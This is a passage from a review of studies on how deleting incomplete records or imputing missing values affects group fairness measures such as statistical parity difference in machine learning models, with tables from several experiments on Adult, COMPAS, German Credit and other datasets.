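Both exceptions come from the credit card data, which has only 27 incomplete rows. If the two groups are the same size and about half the people in each have the favourable outcome, the standard error of SPD is roughly 1/√n, where n is the number of rows. For 27 rows that is 0.19, so the exceptions are weak evidence.

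Much of the supporting evidence is also weak because there are too few incomplete rows to rule out chance. In COMPAS, SPD by race differs by only 0.02 between incomplete and complete rows, while the standard error for the 314 incomplete rows is about 0.06. Among the datasets with a clear row count, only Adult has enough incomplete rows. Its SPD by sex was 0.1117 among incomplete rows and 0.1989 among complete ones, and the standard error for the incomplete rows is below 0.02.

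Even so, deletion barely changes the disparity in the data as a whole, because few rows are incomplete. SPD was smaller with all rows than with complete rows alone in nine of the twelve comparisons, but the averages were nearly equal, at 0.184 and 0.186.

The study also provides little evidence about data with many missing values. In the young offenders data, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues dropped 78 of 100 columns because each was missing more than 30% of its values. To check whether the share of incomplete rows matters, they removed incomplete Titanic rows at random until these made up 2% of the data instead of about 20%. SPD among the remaining incomplete rows hardly changed. But a random sample of incomplete rows has the same SPD on average as the full set, so this check could not have detected a relationship.

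### A small gap can come from low rates in both groups

Bhatti and colleagues object that people with incomplete records may simply have low rates of the favourable outcome in both groups. Suppose that among complete records, 30% of group A and 10% of group B have the favourable outcome, a gap of 20 percentage points. If the rates among incomplete records are 12% and 4%, the gap is only 8 points, although group A is still three times as likely to have the favourable outcome.

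Keeping incomplete records can widen the overall gap. If 10% of group A's records and 50% of group B's are incomplete, the overall rates are 28.2% and 7%, a gap of 21.2 points, which is larger than the gap among the complete records alone. In the Titanic data by class and the autism data by ethnicity, SPD is also larger for all rows than for the complete or the incomplete rows alone. This can happen only if the groups differ in how often their records are incomplete.

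Adult's published documentation provides real data for testing the objection. According to the *uci census codebook*, 23.93% of all 48,842 people earned more than $50,000, compared with 24.78% of the 45,222 with complete records. These figures imply a rate of about 13% among the 3,620 people with incomplete records, roughly half the rate among the others. The next table shows what SPD would be among incomplete records if the gap between groups had shrunk in the same proportion.

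| Adult | SPD, complete rows | SPD expected from the lower rate | SPD found, incomplete rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| By sex | 0.199 | 0.107 | 0.112 |
| By race | 0.104 | 0.056 | 0.036 |

The lower rate accounts for all of the reduction by sex and about 70% of the reduction by race. Most of the missing values in the Adult dataset are in occupation and type of employer, so many of these people may have been out of work, which would keep incomes low in every group.

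Comparing ratios also has a weakness, because the result depends on which outcome counts as favourable. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues point out that if a model decides who gets a subsidy, the favourable prediction is a low income. In the invented example, the rates of the opposite outcome are 70% and 90% among complete records, and 88% and 96% among incomplete ones. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives 0.78 and 0.92, so the incomplete records now look more equal. SPD has the same size whichever outcome is favourable.

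A gap of 8 points affects fewer people than one of 20, but it is not evidence that employers or courts treated people with incomplete records more equally, or that a model would become fairer by learning from those records.

### Decision trees trained on different rows

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues first used a decision tree to test whether a model would also show the smaller disparities. A decision tree sorts people by a series of questions about their data. Their version needs no imputation because, when the value needed to answer a question is missing, the tree uses another column that sorts people in a similar way.

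They trained trees on 75% of each dataset and tested them on the rest, which included people with and without missing values. They repeated this 100 times with different random splits. The figures below are averages over the twelve comparisons.

| Rows used for training | Accuracy | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| All rows | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Complete rows only | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Incomplete rows only | 0.67 | 0.11 |
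| Random sample of complete rows, as many as there are incomplete rows | 0.71 | 0.16 |

Keeping the incomplete rows made no difference on average. Trees trained on all rows had the smaller SPD in seven of the twelve comparisons, but every difference was smaller than the typical variation between the 100 repetitions. The largest difference, 0.022 for the Titanic data by sex, favoured deletion. In the preprint, training on all rows gave the smaller SPD in four of six comparisons, which the researchers described as indicative rather than conclusive.

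Trees trained only on incomplete rows had a much smaller SPD than trees trained on complete rows (0.11 compared with 0.20), but they also had far fewer records to learn from. Training on an equally small sample of complete rows reduced SPD to 0.16, so sample size accounts for about two-fifths of the fall. According to the preprint, sample size explained only part of the improvement, but according to the journal article it was the key factor.

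A small SPD can also come from a poor model, since a model that makes the same prediction for everyone has an SPD of zero. Some of these trees were no more accurate than such a model. In the autism data, the tree trained on incomplete rows was right for 70.3% of people, but predicting "no autism" for everyone would have been right for 73.2%. For the young offenders, even the tree trained on all rows was slightly less accurate than predicting that nobody would reoffend (68.1% against 69.2%).

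The clearest comparison is again on Adult, where the tree trained on incomplete rows had an SPD by sex of 0.164, compared with 0.196 for the tree trained on a same-sized sample of complete rows. Both were about 83% accurate, well above the 76% from predicting a low income for everyone. In this dataset, training on incomplete rows therefore led to smaller disparities at the same size and accuracy. The base-rate objection may apply here too, since a tree trained on rows with few high earners will tend to predict fewer high earners of either sex.

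Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also tried dropping the columns that contained gaps instead of the rows. This kept all the rows and hardly changed average accuracy (0.78) or average SPD (0.21). In the Titanic data, however, dropping age, fare and port of embarkation changed both SPD values: SPD by class fell from 0.35 to 0.17, while SPD by sex rose from 0.67 to 0.90. Fare was closely tied to class, so the tree probably relied more on sex once it could not use fare.

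### Deletion compared with mean and mode imputation

The main experiment used six kinds of model: logistic regression, naive Bayes, a neural network, a random forest (which combines many decision trees), a single decision tree and a linear support vector machine. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues trained each once after deletion and once after mean and mode imputation. They tested both versions on the same people, using imputation to fill any gaps in the test data.

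Imputation generally raised accuracy for almost every kind of model. It usually raised SPD as well. Bhatti and colleagues, who found deletion better for fairness in their own experiments, cite this result as agreeing with theirs.

The two exceptions to the pattern were the Titanic data by class and the random forest, which became clearly more accurate with imputation while its SPD stayed about the same or fell. According to the preprint, single decision trees gained little accuracy, probably because a large block of identical filled-in values distorts the points at which a tree divides people.

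Results often differed more between datasets than between remedies. Every model, with or without imputation, had a smaller SPD than the recorded outcomes in the Adult and autism data, and in the credit card data when grouped by sex. The models had a larger SPD in COMPAS, and in the Titanic data when grouped by sex.

The researchers also measured how much a wrong filled-in value could affect predictions. For each person in the test data, they replaced the value in one column with each of 100 values drawn from that column's distribution, and calculated the percentage of the resulting predictions that had the less common outcome. This percentage is 0% if changing the value never changes the prediction, and reaches its maximum of 50% if the predictions are evenly split.

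The average was below 10% in 115 of 126 combinations of column and model. The exceptions were mostly columns with many categories. The COMPAS column that describes the criminal charge has 438 categories, and its average with logistic regression was 34.8%.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues concluded that incomplete records affect fairness mainly through their recorded values, so errors in the filled-in values do limited harm. But they averaged over everyone in the test data, which could hide a group whose predictions depend heavily on the fill value, as in the loan example with a minimum income of 60.

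### Why accuracy and SPD rose together

A model that makes the same prediction for everyone has an SPD of zero, while a perfect model has the same SPD as the recorded outcomes. As a model becomes more accurate, its SPD therefore tends to move from zero towards that of the outcomes. Imputation gives the model more records to learn from than deletion does, which makes it more accurate and often brings its SPD closer to that of the outcomes.

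The researchers worked out every combination of accuracy and SPD that a model could reach on a given test set, to show how far the two conflict. On a chart, these combinations fill an eight-sided region. One corner represents the perfect model, and the edges leading away from it show the fewest mistakes a model must make to reach a different SPD.

Adult by sex illustrates the calculation. Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, count 32,650 men and 16,192 women in the dataset. The share of high earners is 19.45 percentage points higher among men. A model could close this gap by wrongly predicting a low income for some men or a high income for some women. Changing the predictions for women takes fewer mistakes, because there are half as many women and each mistake shifts their rate twice as far:

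0.1945 × 16,192 / 48,842 = 6.4% of all predictions

A model could therefore have an SPD of zero and be 93.6% accurate. The decision tree trained on all rows was 85.0% accurate and had an SPD of 0.187, so both could in principle have been improved. Nobody can build the model at the edge of the region, because that would require knowing every true outcome and deliberately misclassifying certain women. The region shows only that, at the levels these models reached, SPD did not have to rise with accuracy.

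The researchers then looked for the trade-off frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on both accuracy and SPD. A developer who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose a model outside it. In five of the six comparisons in the preprint, every model on the frontier had been trained on imputed data.

This is compatible with deletion usually giving the smaller SPD. For example, deletion may reduce the SPD of a logistic regression, but a random forest trained on imputed data may still be both more accurate and closer to parity than that logistic regression.

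The researchers still recommend imputation mainly because of the frontier. In the preprint's more cautious wording, it gives developers a wider range of results to choose from. A second reason is that a developer whose model cannot handle missing values must either impute them for new applicants or drop the incomplete columns.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues advise developers to train several kinds of model, with deletion and with imputation, plot accuracy against SPD, and choose according to the needs of the case. They do not promise that imputation will reduce disparities, and they doubt that any one imputation method will work for all models and measures. They also warn that more sophisticated methods, which aim at higher accuracy, could make disparities considerably worse.

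### One fairness measure and an imputed test set

The conclusion that imputation raises disparities applies only to SPD. A perfect model has an equal opportunity difference of zero, so extra accuracy could raise SPD while bringing the groups' true positive rates closer together. The researchers state that other measures led them to similar conclusions, but they report only SPD for their trained models.

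The way they tested the models may also have given imputation an advantage in accuracy. The imputed training data contained the fill values, whereas models trained after deletion were given them only in the test data. The comparison is realistic for a lender whose future applicants will leave some information out, but it does not show which remedy is better if they give complete information.

In *Missing Fairness*, a master's thesis at Aalto University, Fricke (2020) also notes that the original experiments filled in missing values across the whole dataset before training, so the test data influenced the means and modes. This problem probably had little effect on the results because most of the datasets had few incomplete rows.

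### An attempt to verify the finding on new data

Fricke tested whether incomplete records are fairer, using data with far more missing values. The data came from a website where applicants to US law schools report their own grades, test scores and admission decisions. The dataset contained 270,867 applications that had ended in acceptance or rejection, 66% of them incomplete.

Fricke compared groups by four attributes and trained random forests to predict acceptance, calculating the fill values separately for each training set. A positive SPD means the larger group does better.

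| Groups compared | Data, incomplete rows | Data, complete rows | Model after deletion | Model after mean imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Others, African American | −0.058 | 0.081 | 0.247 | 0.209 |
| Others, LGBT | 0.066 | −0.051 | −0.077 | −0.017 |
| Others, underrepresented minority | 0.018 | 0.091 | 0.187 | 0.173 |
| Men, women | −0.049 | −0.026 | −0.008 | −0.017 |

In the data, incomplete rows had the smaller disparity for only two of the four attributes. Fricke acknowledges that this differs from the original finding. The abstract of *Missing fairness*, however, reports a "significant decrease" in bias for the incomplete data.

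The results for the models support imputation more clearly. Mean imputation gave a smaller disparity than deletion for three of the four attributes and raised accuracy from 86.0% to 87.2%. This fits the original study, in which only random forests gained accuracy from imputation without a larger SPD. However, according to the thesis, the models were trained and evaluated on different subsets of the data, so part of the difference may come from who was in the test data.

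The group labels are also unreliable. The website's data labels applicants as African American or LGBT only if their profiles contain certain words, and counts everyone else as outside the group. The LGBT comparison is based on only 253 applicants.

For African American applicants, the model affected the gap in acceptance rates far more than the handling of missing values did. In the full data, their acceptance rate was only 0.4 percentage points below that of other applicants, but the random forest predicted a gap of 20.9 points with mean imputation and 24.7 points with deletion.

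## When deletion and imputation are tested side by side, which leaves smaller disparities?

In direct comparisons, deletion has left the smaller disparities more often than imputation has, but many found no clear difference. The strongest evidence for deletion comes from Bhatti and colleagues, who removed values from complete datasets instead of relying on the few missing values that fairness datasets usually contain.

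### An experiment with 50% missing values

The three datasets were German Credit (1,000 people with good or bad credit risk), Adult (the 45,222 people with complete records) and COMPAS (7,214 people). Bhatti and colleagues removed values from columns strongly related to the outcome: checking account status and credit history in German Credit, capital gain in Adult, and age and an existing risk rating in COMPAS.

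The experiments used a missing rate of 50% so that any effect would be easier to see. Under missing at random (MAR), the chance that a value was missing depended only on the protected attribute, and disadvantaged groups had more missing values.

They compared deletion with mode imputation and two methods that use the other columns. Regression imputation predicts each missing value from those columns. Nearest-neighbour imputation finds the most similar records and takes their average or most common category. They did not test mean imputation, and used the mode even for numerical columns such as capital gain.

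They then trained four kinds of model without the protected attribute: logistic regression, a random forest, boosted decision trees and a support vector machine. They tested each model on a third of the data, from which they had removed no values, and repeated the procedure 20 to 100 times per dataset.

The next table gives p-values from an analysis of variance testing whether the choice of remedy affected the average disparity. A value below 0.05 means that chance alone would rarely produce differences as large as those observed.

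| Dataset and groups | SPD | Equal opportunity difference | False positive rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, sex | 0.027 | 0.045 | 0.120 |
| German Credit, age | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.001 |
| Adult, sex | <0.001 | 0.006 | <0.001 |
| Adult, race | 0.321 | 0.986 | <0.001 |
| COMPAS, sex | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.142 |
| COMPAS, race | 0.045 | 0.155 | 0.036 |

The method of handling missing values had a significant effect on disparity in 13 of the 18 comparisons. Eight of these effects would remain significant after a strict correction for running 18 tests. Across the 13 significant comparisons, deletion most often had the smallest disparity, and mode or nearest-neighbour imputation had the largest.

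The type of model mattered in even more comparisons, 16 of 18. Random forests usually had the smallest disparities and logistic regression the largest. In five comparisons, the effect of the remedy also depended on the model, and deletion with a random forest was often the fairest choice.

The missingness mechanism mattered much less. Its p-value was below 0.05 in four comparisons, but in three its effect depended on the remedy, so Bhatti and colleagues did not treat it as a separate effect. The fourth was the false positive rate gap by race in Adult (p = 0.029). With 18 tests, chance alone would produce about one p-value below 0.05 on average.

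The missingness mechanism and the handling method interacted most clearly on the Adult dataset with groups defined by sex. There, deletion under MAR left the smallest disparities and mode imputation under MCAR the largest, which is surprising because statisticians usually consider MCAR the most harmless mechanism. Mode and nearest-neighbour imputation also tended to raise disparities more than one standard deviation above those of models trained on the complete data.

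The size of deletion's advantage is harder to judge, because the paper tabulates p-values but shows the disparities as box plots. The p-values don't measure that size, since even a small difference becomes statistically significant with enough repetitions.

Smaller disparities came with lower accuracy only in German Credit. In Adult, the method of handling missing values had no detectable effect on accuracy (p = 0.28 in the analysis by sex and 0.75 by race). Nearest-neighbour imputation with logistic regression had both the largest disparities and the lowest accuracy there, while random forests did well on both. COMPAS showed no clear trade-off either.

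### Comparisons on natural gaps

Studies of public datasets that already had missing values favour deletion less clearly. Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Data Cleaning can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-Based Decision Making*, examined datasets on income and credit. They filled missing numerical values with the mean, median or mode, and missing categorical values with either the mode or a constant label marking them as missing.

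As a baseline, the researchers deleted incomplete records from the training data but kept them in the test data, filling the gaps there with the mean or the constant label. They trained 100 models for each combination of dataset, remedy and model type (logistic regression, nearest neighbours or boosted decision trees).

They measured SPD, the equal opportunity difference and the precision gap. Precision is the share of approved people who have the favourable outcome, such as repaying a loan. The table shows how often imputation significantly widened or narrowed each disparity compared with deletion.

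| Groups and measure | Wider with imputation | Narrower with imputation | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute, SPD | 36.1% | 24.1% | 39.8% |
| One attribute, equal opportunity difference | 37.0% | 14.8% | 48.2% |
| One attribute, precision gap | 22.2% | 30.6% | 47.2% |
| Two attributes, SPD | 38.9% | 22.2% | 38.9% |
| Two attributes, equal opportunity difference | 22.2% | 27.8% | 50.0% |
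| Two attributes, precision gap | 5.6% | 51.9% | 42.5% |

The two-attribute comparisons are between people disadvantaged on both attributes and people privileged on both, such as Black women and white men, so they leave out people disadvantaged on only one.

When the researchers compared groups by one attribute, imputation widened the equal opportunity difference, compared with deletion, more than twice as often as it narrowed it. With two attributes, it narrowed that difference slightly more often than it widened it. Imputation usually narrowed the precision gap in both kinds of comparison, and did so in the overwhelming majority of cases with two attributes. It reduced accuracy in only 13% of the single-attribute cases.

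These percentages combine several imputation methods, so they do not give separate results for the mean and the mode. The choice of method for categorical columns seems to matter. Among the cases where imputation improved fairness, 35 used the constant label and 18 used the mode. Guha and colleagues suggest that the constant label helps because it lets a model learn which values were missing. The cases come from a few shared datasets, so they are not independent evidence.

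Schelter, He and colleagues (2019), in *FairPrep*, found that neither deletion nor imputation clearly left smaller disparities on the Adult dataset. They used a version with 32,561 records, of which 2,399 (7.4%) were incomplete, and compared white people with everyone else. Their 530 runs covered logistic regression and decision trees, with and without methods for reducing disparities.

Imputing missing values instead of deleting incomplete records raised accuracy very slightly and had no significant effect on disparate impact. Disparate impact is the unprivileged group's rate of favourable predictions divided by the privileged group's rate.

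However, this comparison used Datawig, a deep learning method that predicts missing values from the other columns. For mode imputation, Schelter and colleagues reported only accuracy, which was about the same as with Datawig. They attributed the similarity to a few categories being much more common than the rest in the columns with missing values. Mode imputation may have had a similarly small effect on disparate impact, but the experiment did not show this.

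Models were more accurate for people with imputed values than for people with complete records. People with incomplete records were less likely to have high incomes, and low earners were easier to classify, so the higher accuracy does not mean that the imputed values were especially good.

### Artificial gaps based on plausible behaviour

*Still More Shades of Null* (Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison. It tests 29,736 combinations of data, model and method for handling missing values, using seven datasets from areas such as lending, hiring and health care. The 15 methods include deletion and filling gaps with the median or mode.

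The researchers introduced gaps at a rate of 30% into both the training and the test data, following rules meant to resemble real behaviour. In a diabetes dataset, for example, the missing at random (MAR) rule made a family history of diabetes twice as likely to be missing for women as for men. The missing not at random (MNAR) rule made it five times as likely to be missing for people who had such a history as for people who did not.

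Deletion usually made predictions worse, especially in the small diabetes dataset, where the F1 score fell by as much as 0.1 under MNAR. Median and mode imputation was sometimes competitive with much more complicated methods.

The main fairness results are gaps in true positive rates for the most accurate type of model on each dataset. Almost every imputation method left a gap close to that of the same type of model trained on complete data. This held whether the original gap was near zero, as in the heart disease data, or about 0.2, as in the bank marketing data. Arif Khan and colleagues found only weak evidence that MAR or MNAR led to larger gaps than MCAR, which agrees with the small effect of the missingness mechanism in the experiment with 50% missing values.

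Deletion reduced the gap in the bank marketing data under MAR and MNAR. The researchers attribute this to their rules for which values go missing, under which people from disadvantaged groups withhold information that could hurt their chances, so deletion removes some of those groups' least favourable records. This result comes from a single dataset, on which even the best model had an F1 score of only 0.32 because just 11.7% of people had the favourable outcome.

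Arif Khan and colleagues nevertheless oppose deletion. They interpret the results of Martínez-Plumed and colleagues as a sign that excluding people with missing values can make a model less fair. Their own experiment better supports a different objection, that deletion makes predictions less reliable. They retrained each model on 50 random samples of the training data and checked how consistently it classified the same people. Deletion made predictions less consistent under every missingness mechanism in the diabetes data, but only under MNAR in German Credit.

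The experiment also showed that filling in missing values equally well for each group does not ensure that the model treats the groups equally. The researchers measured how far each group's filled-in values departed from the true distribution. In German Credit with mixed mechanisms, five methods differed widely on this measure, but all led to a true positive rate gap of about 0.02. In the diabetes data under MAR, the departure was almost equal between groups for four methods, but the resulting true positive rate gaps ranged from 0.04 to 0.12.

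### Mean and mode imputation compared with complete data

Caton, Malisetty and Haas (2022), in *Impact of Imputation Strategies on Fairness in Machine Learning*, compared nine imputation methods in 208,800 runs but did not test deletion. They removed 1%, 5% or 10% of the values in randomly chosen columns of the German Credit, Adult and COMPAS datasets under MCAR. After imputation, they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a linear support vector machine, and compared the results with those for the complete data.

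These rates are lower than in the other experiments with artificial gaps, but they apply to each affected column, so with 10% of the values missing in each of ten columns, deletion would have discarded about 65% of the records. The imputation method and the type of model affected all ten fairness results, while the percentage missing had no significant effect on six of them.

The researchers ranked all 33 combinations of model and imputation method, including models trained on complete data. The next table gives average ranks for group fairness (lower is better), based on four measures across the three datasets.

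| Treatment | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No values removed | 1.33 | 2.50 | 2.17 |
| Mode, categorical columns | 2.75 | 4.29 | 3.08 |
| Nearest neighbours, categorical columns | 3.42 | 4.71 | 2.75 |
| Mean, numerical columns | 7.50 | 12.67 | 17.29 |
| Nearest neighbours, numerical columns | 5.75 | 14.71 | 16.25 |

The type of column seems to explain most of mode imputation's large apparent advantage over mean imputation. Caton and colleagues used the mode only for categorical columns and the mean only for numerical ones. They used nearest-neighbour imputation for both, and it ranked about as well as the mode in categorical columns and about as badly as the mean in numerical columns. They note that the datasets they selected have fewer categorical columns.

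The ranking also differs from the results of Bhatti and colleagues, whose experiment found the smallest disparities with random forests. In the ranking, random forests were among the worst for fairness after imputation in numerical columns, although they ranked well on accuracy and related measures. A developer cannot assume that a type of model that was fair in one experiment will be fair in another.

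Caton and colleagues give two different accounts of whether imputation increases disparities. In their discussion, they write that imputing missing values reduced fairness "in all cases" compared with complete data. But when describing their plots, they report that most imputation methods for numerical columns, including the mean, brought both the equal opportunity difference and a measure combining gaps in true and false positive rates by sex closer to zero than complete data did.

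The ranking supports the first account, because models trained on complete data had better average ranks than the same models after imputation. The plots may be misleading because they pool the three datasets, a practice that Bhatti and colleagues criticize. COMPAS contributed 88,200 runs, German Credit 64,800 and Adult 55,800. If the mix of datasets differed between methods for numerical columns and methods for categorical columns, the pooled results could shift even if no model became fairer.

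The same plot also mixes positive and negative differences, which adds to the problem. This is because the researchers treated men as the privileged group in all three datasets, although women in COMPAS are rearrested less often.

### Does the share of missing data explain the conflict?

The table sets the studies that compared deletion with imputation side by side. It includes Fricke's thesis on law school applicants.

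| Study | Gaps | How common | Which had smaller disparities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez-Plumed and colleagues | Natural | 3% to 20% of records | Usually deletion (SPD) |
| Schelter and colleagues | Natural | 7% of records | No significant difference |
| Guha and colleagues | Natural | Varied by dataset | Depended on the measure |
| Fricke | Natural | 66% of records | Imputation for three of four attributes (SPD) |
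| Arif Khan and colleagues | Artificial | 30% | Usually similar, deletion in one dataset |
| Bhatti and colleagues | Artificial | 50% | Usually deletion |

The share of missing data probably affects how much the choice between deletion and imputation can change disparities. When 7% of records are incomplete, both methods produce nearly the same training data, so it is unsurprising that Schelter and colleagues found no effect.

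But the share of missing data does not explain which remedy does better. Deletion did well when half of the values in selected columns were missing, and imputation did well when 66% of law school applications were incomplete. Even on the same dataset, a large increase in missing values may not matter. When half of the capital gains values in Adult were missing, Bhatti and colleagues found that the choice of remedy had no significant effect on SPD by race (p = 0.32). This is consistent with the results for Adult with 7% of records incomplete, where the researchers also compared rates of favourable predictions by race.

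Random variation may account for some of the small differences. In a separate experiment of 1,344 runs on German Credit, Schelter and colleagues compared tuned models with models left at default settings. In many cases, the tuned models were more accurate and their disparities varied less from one random split of the data to another. One remedy can therefore look fairer by chance when the model is untuned, especially in a dataset of only 1,000 people.

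### Does deletion look fairer because it produces weaker models?

Deletion leaves less training data, which can weaken a model, and weaker models tend to have a smaller SPD. If this explained the results, deletion would reduce accuracy wherever it reduced disparities.

German Credit fits this explanation. Deletion leaves at most about 330 of its roughly 667 training records, and smaller disparities came with lower accuracy. The results of Martínez-Plumed and colleagues also fit, since imputation usually raised both accuracy and SPD.

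Weaker models can explain only part of deletion's advantage, because they do not account for the result on Adult. About 15,000 of Adult's 30,000 training records remain after deletion, which is enough to train a good model. The choice of remedy had no detectable effect on accuracy, but it had a highly significant effect on SPD by sex.

Even if accuracy stays the same, deletion may also shrink the statistical parity difference (SPD) by producing a model that approves fewer people in every group. A mismatch between the training and test data can cause this drop in approvals.

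### Complete or imputed test data

Deletion often had the smaller SPD whether the test data were complete or imputed. Bhatti and colleagues tested their models on complete records, while Guha and colleagues and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues filled the gaps in their test data. Testing a model on the same kind of data it was trained on might favour deletion when the test records are complete, but it should favour imputation when the gaps are filled.

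An invented example shows how this could happen. Of 1,000 people in the training data, 100 have capital gains, and 60 of these have high incomes. Of the 900 people without capital gains, 180 have high incomes, so there are 240 high earners in total. The capital gain entry is missing at random for half of the people in each category.

After deletion, a model learns the true rates of high earners, which are 60% among people with capital gains and 20% among people without. Mode imputation fills every gap with zero, the most common value. The training data then show zero for 950 people, including 50 who have capital gains. Of these 950, 210 are high earners, so the model learns a rate of 22.1% for people without capital gains.

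The table gives the number of high earners that each model would expect among 1,000 new people with the same incomes and capital gains.

| Training data | New records complete | Half of new entries missing and filled with zero |
|---|---|---|
| After deletion | 240 | 220 |
| After mode imputation | 259 | 240 |

Each model's expected number of high earners is correct when the new data match its training data. Otherwise, the model trained after mode imputation overestimates the number on complete records, and the model trained after deletion underestimates it on imputed records. In both columns, the expected number is lower after deletion. This can mean fewer favourable predictions, which often reduces SPD.

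The direction depends on the fill value. In this example, people with the most common value are less likely to have the favourable outcome. If the most common value were a favourable one, such as owning a home, deletion would lead to higher expectations than mode imputation in both columns. So whether deletion or imputation has the smaller SPD could differ between columns or datasets.

This mechanism would fit the results for Adult, where the remedy significantly affected the false positive rate gap by sex and by race. After mode imputation, a model would overestimate the chance that people without capital gains have high incomes. The extra false positives would mainly be people who resemble high earners in other ways, such as education or working hours. If these people were more often men or white, the gap would widen. Bhatti and colleagues did not report how many people each model classified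 as high earners, so their results cannot confirm this.

A direct test would score the same trained models on both complete records and records with imputed values. Bhatti et al. and Guha et al. each scored models on only one of these two kinds of records.

### The choice of measure and groups

The data best support the explanation that the result depends on how disparity is measured, because it changed direction within a single study. Guha and colleagues found that imputation more often widened the statistical parity difference and the equal opportunity difference when they compared people by one attribute, but more often narrowed the precision gap. The equal opportunity result reversed when they compared people by two attributes at once.

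Bhatti and colleagues reached similar conclusions with three measures, but SPD depends on the other two, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were unrelated. None of the three compares precision.

The evidence for deletion is mainly about who gets approved. Based on the same study, a lender who wants approved borrowers in each group to be equally likely to repay could prefer imputation.

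### What artificial gaps leave out

Whether the gaps in the data are natural or artificial does not by itself explain why the results differ. With natural gaps, deletion left smaller disparities in some comparisons, imputation did in others, and neither had an advantage in *FairPrep*. With artificial gaps, deletion had a fairly consistent advantage in one study, while the two methods gave mostly similar results in another.

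The rules for creating artificial missing values matter more. Deletion poses the greatest risk to fairness when missingness depends on both group and outcome, as in the loan example.

Bhatti and colleagues made values missing by chance, according to the protected attribute, or according to the value itself. Under these rules, people in the same group with the same predictors are equally likely to have a missing value whether or not their outcome is favourable, so deletion leaves the relation between predictors and outcome within each group intact. The single-mechanism rules in *Still More Shades of Null* also use protected attributes and the missing values themselves, without referring directly to the outcome.

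This may also explain why the missingness mechanism had so little effect. Under both MAR and MNAR, as the researchers created them, deletion did not introduce a false relation into the data for the model to learn.

Disparities grew when Goel and colleagues deleted the training records of people with a low predicted chance of the favourable outcome. In the experiment with 50% missing values, missingness was not tied so closely to the outcome. Bhatti and colleagues call their result reassuring because deletion is so widely used, but that reassurance applies only when missingness is unrelated to the outcome among people in the same group with the same predictor values.

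## Do other ways of handling gaps treat groups more equally?

Deletion discards the known values in an incomplete record, and mean or mode imputation ignores them when filling the gap. If an applicant leaves income blank, a lender could instead estimate it from the applicant's job and housing, add an input that marks it as missing, or train the model with a penalty for disparities between groups.

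### Predicting the missing value

Predictive imputation estimates each missing value from the person's other data. If nurses in the loan data earn 45 on average, it fills in 45 for a nurse with no recorded income, instead of the overall mean of 57.1. When group membership is the only column that helps predict the missing value, the estimate is the group's mean and has the same weaknesses.

Prediction is harder when several columns have gaps, because the predictors are incomplete too. MICE, the chained-equations method that Jeanselme and colleagues tested on hospital records, gets round this by repetition:

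1. Fill every gap with a placeholder, such as the column mean.
2. Take one column, fit a regression of its recorded values on the other columns, and replace its placeholders with random draws around the regression's predictions.
3. Do the same for every other incomplete column, and repeat the cycle until the results settle.
4. Run the whole procedure again with new random draws, to produce several completed datasets.

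The last step makes this multiple imputation. The analyst fits a model to each completed dataset and averages the results. If an applicant's estimated chance of repaying is 40%, 52% and 61% in three datasets, the average is 51%, and the spread shows how much the answer depends on the missing income. For an estimate such as a group's average income, the variance with m datasets is

total variance = V_within + (1 + 1/m) × V_between

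V_within is the average variance inside each dataset, and V_between is the variance of the estimate from one dataset to the next. Filling each gap only once leaves out V_between, which makes estimates look too precise, especially for a group with many gaps. Multiple imputation corrects this problem, but not a systematic error that all the datasets share, such as overestimating incomes that people left blank because they were low.

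### Larger errors for some groups

Zhang and Long (2021), in *Fairness in Missing Data Imputation*, measured how accurately seven imputation methods filled gaps for different groups. They removed values from COMPAS and two medical datasets under 11 different rules and repeated each experiment 50 times. The software they used for MICE produces only one completed dataset by default, so the results probably describe single predictions, not multiple imputation.

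The next table gives differences in reconstruction error for five COMPAS columns, including age and number of prior offences, with values missing completely at random (MCAR). The columns share a scale on which mean imputation has an error of about 1. MissForest works like MICE but uses random forests and no random draws.

| Method | Men minus women, 10% missing | Men minus women, 90% missing | Black minus white, 10% missing | Black minus white, 90% missing |
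|---|---|---|---|---|
| MICE | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| MissForest | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.59 |
| Group-specific means | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

All seven methods filled gaps less accurately for men than for women, and less accurately for Black people than for white people. For six of the seven, both differences were larger with 90% of values missing than with 10%.

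The bottom row shows the source of most of the difference by sex. Group-specific means are right on average under MCAR, so they are less accurate for men only because men's values in these columns vary more than women's. Predictive imputation narrows the difference only to the extent that the other columns predict that variation. With 10% missing, MICE cut the difference from 0.55 to 0.45. With 90% missing, MICE had almost no effect on it, and MissForest had an overall error of 1.09, which was worse than mean imputation.

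A group's error also rises when more of its values are missing. The effect was clearest in gene expression data from 649 patients in an Alzheimer's study. With half of the values missing for everyone, nearest-neighbour imputation's error was 0.09 higher for men than for women. When Zhang and Long removed 90% of men's values and 10% of women's, men's error was 0.52 higher. When they reversed the rates, women's error was 0.32 higher. The difference shifted in the same directions with all seven methods. In COMPAS the effect was weaker, and men's error stayed higher even when women had nine times as many gaps.

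Zhang and Long also suggest that small groups fare worse. Nearly all the patients in the gene data were white, and errors were usually larger for the others. But the experiment does not isolate the effect of group size, because the other patients' values also varied more, so even group-specific means would have been less accurate for them.

### An evenness score that ignores groups

In *Uncovering Algorithmic Fairness in Deep Learning–Based Imputation of Multivariate Clinical Time Series*, Muniz, Lima and colleagues report a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. They took hourly measurements from about 12,000 intensive care patients, hid 10% of the values at random, and used each of five neural networks to fill them in. The average absolute error ranged from 0.241 for the most accurate network, SAITS, to 0.672 for the least accurate, MRNN.

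The paper measures fairness with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it is 0 if all errors are the same size and approaches 1 if a few errors make up almost all of the total error. SAITS scored 0.615 and MRNN 0.439. The paper's abstract calls SAITS the least fair network, but its results table gives a higher Gini coefficient, 0.639, for another network, BRITS.

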